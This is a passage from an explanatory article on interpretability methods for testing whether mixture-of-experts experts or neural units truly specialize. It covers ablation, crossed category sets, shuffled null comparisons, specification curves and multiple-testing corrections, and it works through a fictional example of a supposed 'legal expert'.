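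Interventions can also make a unit seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe research on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately stopped normal singing, but permanently damaging it impaired singing only briefly. The sudden silencing had also disturbed the circuits that receive input from the region. Switching off a neuron in a network can similarly give later layers input unlike any they received in training. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

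Some selective parts even interfere with the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for selective attention heads in 12 combinations of task and small language model, then removed them. It found five kinds of head: primary causes, secondary causes, correlates, interferers and heads with no effect. The heads responsible for the task differed in every combination, so a head's role in one task is little help in predicting its role in another.

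### Sorting the damage into categories

Intervention tests whether a unit matters, but researchers still have to choose the tasks on which to measure the damage. The bed unit seemed unimportant when researchers measured overall accuracy, but important when they measured accuracy on each kind of scene. The effect of removing "Chinese" neurons depended on whether researchers had selected them using exam questions, and both tests of Chinese were exams. A test of essay writing in Chinese might have reversed the result.

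A double dissociation can also stay hidden under the wrong categories. Expert B, from the worked example, receives all the legal words and all the biological punctuation, and its partner receives the rest. Suppose that removing an expert makes the model fail on every token that the expert would have received. The damage, in percentage points, is then:

| Expert removed | Law | Biology | Words | Punctuation | Legal words | Legal punctuation | Biological words | Biological punctuation |
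|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Its partner | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An analyst who sorted the damage by subject alone, or by words and punctuation alone, would conclude that the model needs both experts equally for everything. The double dissociation is complete here, but it is visible only in the four combined categories.

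## How to test whether a specialization claim depends on its categories

Most of the misleading labels in these studies came from trying one category set on one dataset. An analyst can guard against this in eight steps:

1. Write down the claim with its category set and dataset.
2. Find the unit on one dataset and test it on another.
3. Score it under at least one rival category set.
4. Cross the two sets.
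5. Compare the score with scores for shuffled categories of the same number and size.
6. Compare coarse and fine categories only against matched null comparisons.
7. Switch the unit off and measure the damage to target and non-target categories.
8. Report every category set tried.

### Is expert 17 a legal expert?

Suppose an analyst reports that "expert 17 is a legal expert". The model and its numbers are fictional. Each layer has 64 experts and uses eight per token, so each expert receives 12.5 per cent of the tokens on average.

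The full claim is that, in one collection of court judgments and web pages sorted into ten subjects, the router sends 37.5 per cent of the legal tokens to expert 17, compared with 12.5 per cent of all tokens, a ratio of 3.

The analyst noticed expert 17 because it had the highest of the layer's 640 scores (64 experts times ten subjects), and the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a label on data that wasn't used to choose it. Holding back half of the same collection would address luck, but the BERT neurons are a reason to use a different collection. In the analyst's second collection, which has 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each, 200 of them legal, expert 17's ratio is 2.4.

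A good rival category set comes from the most plausible alternative explanation. Many of the expert's snippets contain case citations and section numbers, so the analyst sorts the tokens by whether they belong to a citation. Expert 17 receives 57 per cent of the citation tokens, a ratio of 4.5. Legal documents are full of citations, though, so a preference for either could look like a preference for both. Crossing the two sets separates them:

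| Tokens | Number in the text | Sent to expert 17 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, in citations | 40,000 | 24,000 | 60% |
| Legal, elsewhere | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10% |
| Other subjects, in citations | 50,000 | 27,000 | 54% |
| Other subjects, elsewhere | 850,000 | 68,000 | 8% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 12.5% |

Being in a citation raises the expert's share by 46 to 50 percentage points, while being in a legal document raises it by only two to six. This could also explain why the ratio fell. If citations made up 55 per cent of the legal tokens in the first collection and 40 per cent in the second, the same expert would have a ratio of 3 in the second. In a collection of rental contracts with no citations, it would receive 10 per cent of the legal tokens, which is less than its average.

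For the shuffled comparison, the analyst assigns the label "legal" to 200 documents at random, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this many times. The labels must be shuffled by whole document because tokens from the same document tend to go to the same experts. If the expert's share varies between documents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 95 per cent of the shuffled ratios fall between 0.9 and 1.1. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would make that range about seven times too narrow.

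The legal label easily passes this test, even though it is mostly wrong, because shuffling also removes the categories' connection to citations. A stricter test shuffles the subject labels separately among citation tokens and among all other tokens. The ratio for "legal" then averages 2.2, so citations alone account for nearly all of the original 2.4.

The analyst might also wonder whether the expert prefers narrow topics. The expert's Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0.026 with ten subjects to 0.070 with 1,000 topics of two documents each. A matched null comparison, which assigns documents to topics at random within each subject and keeps every topic's size, gives 0.064. Most of the increase (0.038 of 0.044) therefore comes from using smaller categories.

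Finally, the analyst switches off expert 17 and, separately, expert 40, which receives equally many tokens. The table gives the drop in next-token accuracy, in percentage points:

| Expert removed | Legal citations | Other legal text | Non-legal citations | Other non-legal text | All legal | All non-legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

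The last two columns show a double dissociation. Removing expert 17 harms legal text more than removing expert 40 does, while removing expert 40 does slightly more harm to everything else. An analyst who measured only those columns would have confirmed the wrong label, because the first four columns show that the damage depends on whether the text contains citations.

"Citation expert" is a better label, but it covers only 41 per cent of the expert's input. The analyst also derived it from the second collection, so it needs testing on a third. The final report should list all four category sets: the ten subjects, citations, the crossed set and the 1,000 topics.

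### How often ablation supports a label

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied several of these steps to sparse-autoencoder features in two small Pythia language models. It used separate data to train the autoencoders, label the features and test the labels. Each label was the next token that occurred most disproportionately when the feature was active. The researchers then removed each feature and checked whether predictions of that token got worse by more than other predictions did.

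Of the 405 strongly associated features that could be tested, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity but different labels. The labels therefore carry information about what the features do, although more than half of the strongly associated features failed the test.

Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. To check its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that, by their calculations, should affect a particular token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions, and 40 per cent of the labelled features passed. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so a label's failure in that model is hard to interpret. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, the results supported 65 per cent of the labels. The categories were also very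 narrow. A feature that helps to predict many legal words would be tested only on the word most associated with it.

### Running every defensible analysis

Psychologists have a systematic way to show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) points out that the same raw data can be processed into many datasets, each of which may give a different result. It recommends analyzing all the reasonable versions and reporting the full range of results.

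Specification-curve analysis is a form of this. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applied it to a published finding that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The paper listed five decisions behind the finding, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure femininity, and the reasonable alternatives for each. Combining the alternatives gave 1,728 analyses. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most of the analyses estimated more deaths, as the original study had, but the increase was statistically significant in only 37.

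The researchers plot the estimates from lowest to highest and mark below each one the choices that produced it, so a reader can see which decisions matter. To test the curve as a whole, they shuffle the names among the hurricanes and run all 1,728 analyses again. They repeat this many times to see what the curve would look like if names had no effect.

For expert 17, the analyst could identify legal documents by a library's subject headings, by the website they came from, or with a classifier. Combining these three methods with two collections, two rules for which tokens to count, and a choice between counting tokens and adding up routing weights would give 24 analyses. If the 12 lowest ratios all came from the same collection, the curve would show it. For the joint test, the analyst would shuffle the subject labels among documents and recalculate all 24 ratios.

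Simonsohn and colleagues include an analysis if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. By the same standard, a category set is defensible if it defines law as the claim does, people can apply its labels consistently, and each category contains enough documents. It should also differ meaningfully from the other sets, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the scores.

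Two defensible sets of categories may still answer different questions. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, distinguishes analyses that researchers could justify individually from analyses that are interchangeable. Library headings and a classifier are two ways to find legal text, so they belong on the same curve. Sorting by citations tests a different claim, so it belongs in the crossed table. Putting it on the curve would mix up disagreement about what counts as law with the difference between law and citations.

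Short and colleagues also warn against reading the number of favourable analyses as a probability. If 20 of the 24 analyses favoured the legal label, that would not mean the label had an 83 per cent chance of being right. Adding ten more lists of legal websites could change the percentage without adding much evidence.

The closest application to neural networks varies the analysis settings but not the categories. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as performing a task inside a model. The task was completing sentences with the right person's name, and the model was GPT-2 small. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and reduced each circuit to a short description of its size and location. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different descriptions 73 per cent of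 the time. The most common description placed the circuit mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and it fell to 27 per cent among circuits of the same size. Size also distorted the null comparison with random circuits, which disagreed less than the discovered circuits overall (68 against 73 per cent) but more at a fixed size (42 against 27 per cent). Comparisons of specialization scores at different granularities can mislead in the same way.

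Mahale proposes that a company should rely on such a description in a regulatory filing only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses produce it, for instance 80 per cent. This would expose fragile claims, but a company could raise the share by including many similar analyses. The share can also shift by accident. In Mahale's study, one of the four metrics supplied 52 per cent of the usable results because the others often produced no circuit.

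### How many specialists chance produces

Suppose a model has 16 layers of 64 experts, and none of its 1,024 experts has any preference. An analyst tests each expert for a preference for each of ten subjects, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That makes 10,240 tests, and about 512 of them will be positive by chance. If the tests are independent, the proportion of experts that appear to specialize in at least one subject is

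$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40,$$

or about 411 experts. With the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, it would be 95 per cent, or 969 experts. The analyst could give nearly every expert a speciality, and each would have a significant test behind it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scan experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which some directions of activity correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive.

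The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,240 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false specialist below 5 per cent, but it may miss many real ones.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

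$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. On average, at most a proportion $q$ of the accepted results are false. If 400 of the 10,240 tests pass with $q = 0.05$, the analyst should expect no more than about 20 false ones. Zhou and colleagues used this procedure when they tested which experts held more than their share of a group's neurons. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Subject scores do not quite fit, because an expert that receives a larger share of law must receive a smaller share of something else.

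Any correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every category set the analyst tried. Someone who tests five lists of ten subjects and publishes only the list with the most impressive results has made 50 comparisons per expert.

Correcting for multiple tests also increases the number of shuffles needed. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so at the 5 per cent level 20 shuffles are enough for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 10,240 tests requires more than 200,000.

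Another method, called knockoffs, compares each feature with a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the category being tested. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used it to test 512 features of a small Pythia model for a link with the sentiment of a text. The method accepts features whose link with sentiment is clearly stronger than that of their copies. It accepted 129, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries, or about 13. The guarantee behind that target relies on a simplified statistical model of the features' activity, and the test covered only one category, sentiment.

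Correcting for chance cannot remove real signals unrelated to what the network learned, such as the information about its input that even a random network passes on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends also comparing results with those from a randomized network.

### What stability guarantees cover

Recent work offers mathematical guarantees for unit labels. Yan and colleagues prove that the label with the highest score on a sample is close to the best label on the list. They assume that the list is finite and that the inputs are independent random draws from the population of interest. If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured scores of all $|C|$ labels are within

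$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their true values, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The true score of the chosen label is then at most $2r$ below that of the best one. The size of the list appears because every additional label is another opportunity for a large error.

With 10,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, the possible shortfall is 0.035 for a list of ten labels and 0.052 for a list of 20,000. A much longer list therefore adds only 0.017 to the possible shortfall. For IoU, however, $n$ counts only the pictures that activate the unit or contain the concept. With 500 such pictures and 1,000 labels, the possible shortfall is 0.21. Most of the IoU scores in the Network Dissection studies are lower than that, so the guarantee would be useless.

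Their other guarantee is that the set of labels from their stability check on resamples of the probe dataset probably contains the right label, provided that the right label is on the list and its true score beats every other label's by a fixed margin. If "citation" was not on the list, expert 17 could get the label "legal" in every resample. A list with near-synonyms such as "TV" and "screen" may not meet the margin condition. The proof also assumes that the resamples are independent experiments, although they all reuse the same pictures, so the stated probability is probably too high.

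The stability of unit labels varies greatly between networks. The label Network Dissection gave a unit most often appeared, on average, in 79 per cent of resamples for ResNet-50, but in only 28 per cent for another image classifier, ConvNeXt-Base.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search for a circuit on copies of the dataset with random examples deleted, and leaves components unclassified if their results are not consistent enough. The certified circuit is guaranteed to stay the same if someone deliberately changes up to a certain number of examples. The guarantee applies to a particular concept dataset and a specified kind of change. It would not cover replacing Quora questions with Wikipedia sentences, as in the BERT study, because that changes far more than a few examples.

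### What the tests cost

Most of these checks need little extra computing. For CLIP-Dissect, Yan and colleagues found that 100 resamples added only about 30 per cent to the running time, because the program calculates the activations once and reuses them. An analyst can likewise record the routing once and then apply any number of category sets to it. Labelling the data takes the most work, especially for a crossed design, which needs enough examples of every combination of categories.

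Ablation takes more computation. Removing each of 1,024 experts in turn and running a million tokens each time means processing about a billion tokens. But if the analyst saves the result for every token, they can regroup the effects under a new category set without running the model again. It makes sense to try a second dataset and a rival category set first, since either may refute the claim and make ablation unnecessary. Someone who is only looking for ideas can skip most of the procedure, as long as they do not present the ideas as findings.

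### Naming the range of a claim

A test should not require a specialization claim to hold under every possible set of categories, because no claim would pass. Any expert is a perfect specialist if the categories are "tokens the router sends to this expert" and "all other tokens", and no expert is a specialist if everything belongs to one category.

Researchers can meet a weaker standard by stating the range of categories and data over which they tested a claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that no choice of question, type of explanation and measure of error is correct for every purpose. Once researchers fix those choices, how well an explanation fits is a fact about the network. Hu and colleagues also count the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for an interpretation.

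If a third collection gave similar results, the analyst could write: "In two collections of English documents, the router sent 55 to 57 per cent of citation tokens and about 8 per cent of other tokens to expert 17. Among ten subjects, law made little further difference. We did not test conversations, computer code or other languages."

An analyst who states the range can still choose a flattering one, but readers can notice this and check whether the claim covers their own use. An auditor monitoring a chatbot's advice on rental contracts would have good reason to watch expert 17 if it were described only as a "legal expert". The longer statement shows that the expert responds mainly to citations, which such conversations seldom contain, and that nobody has tested it on conversations.
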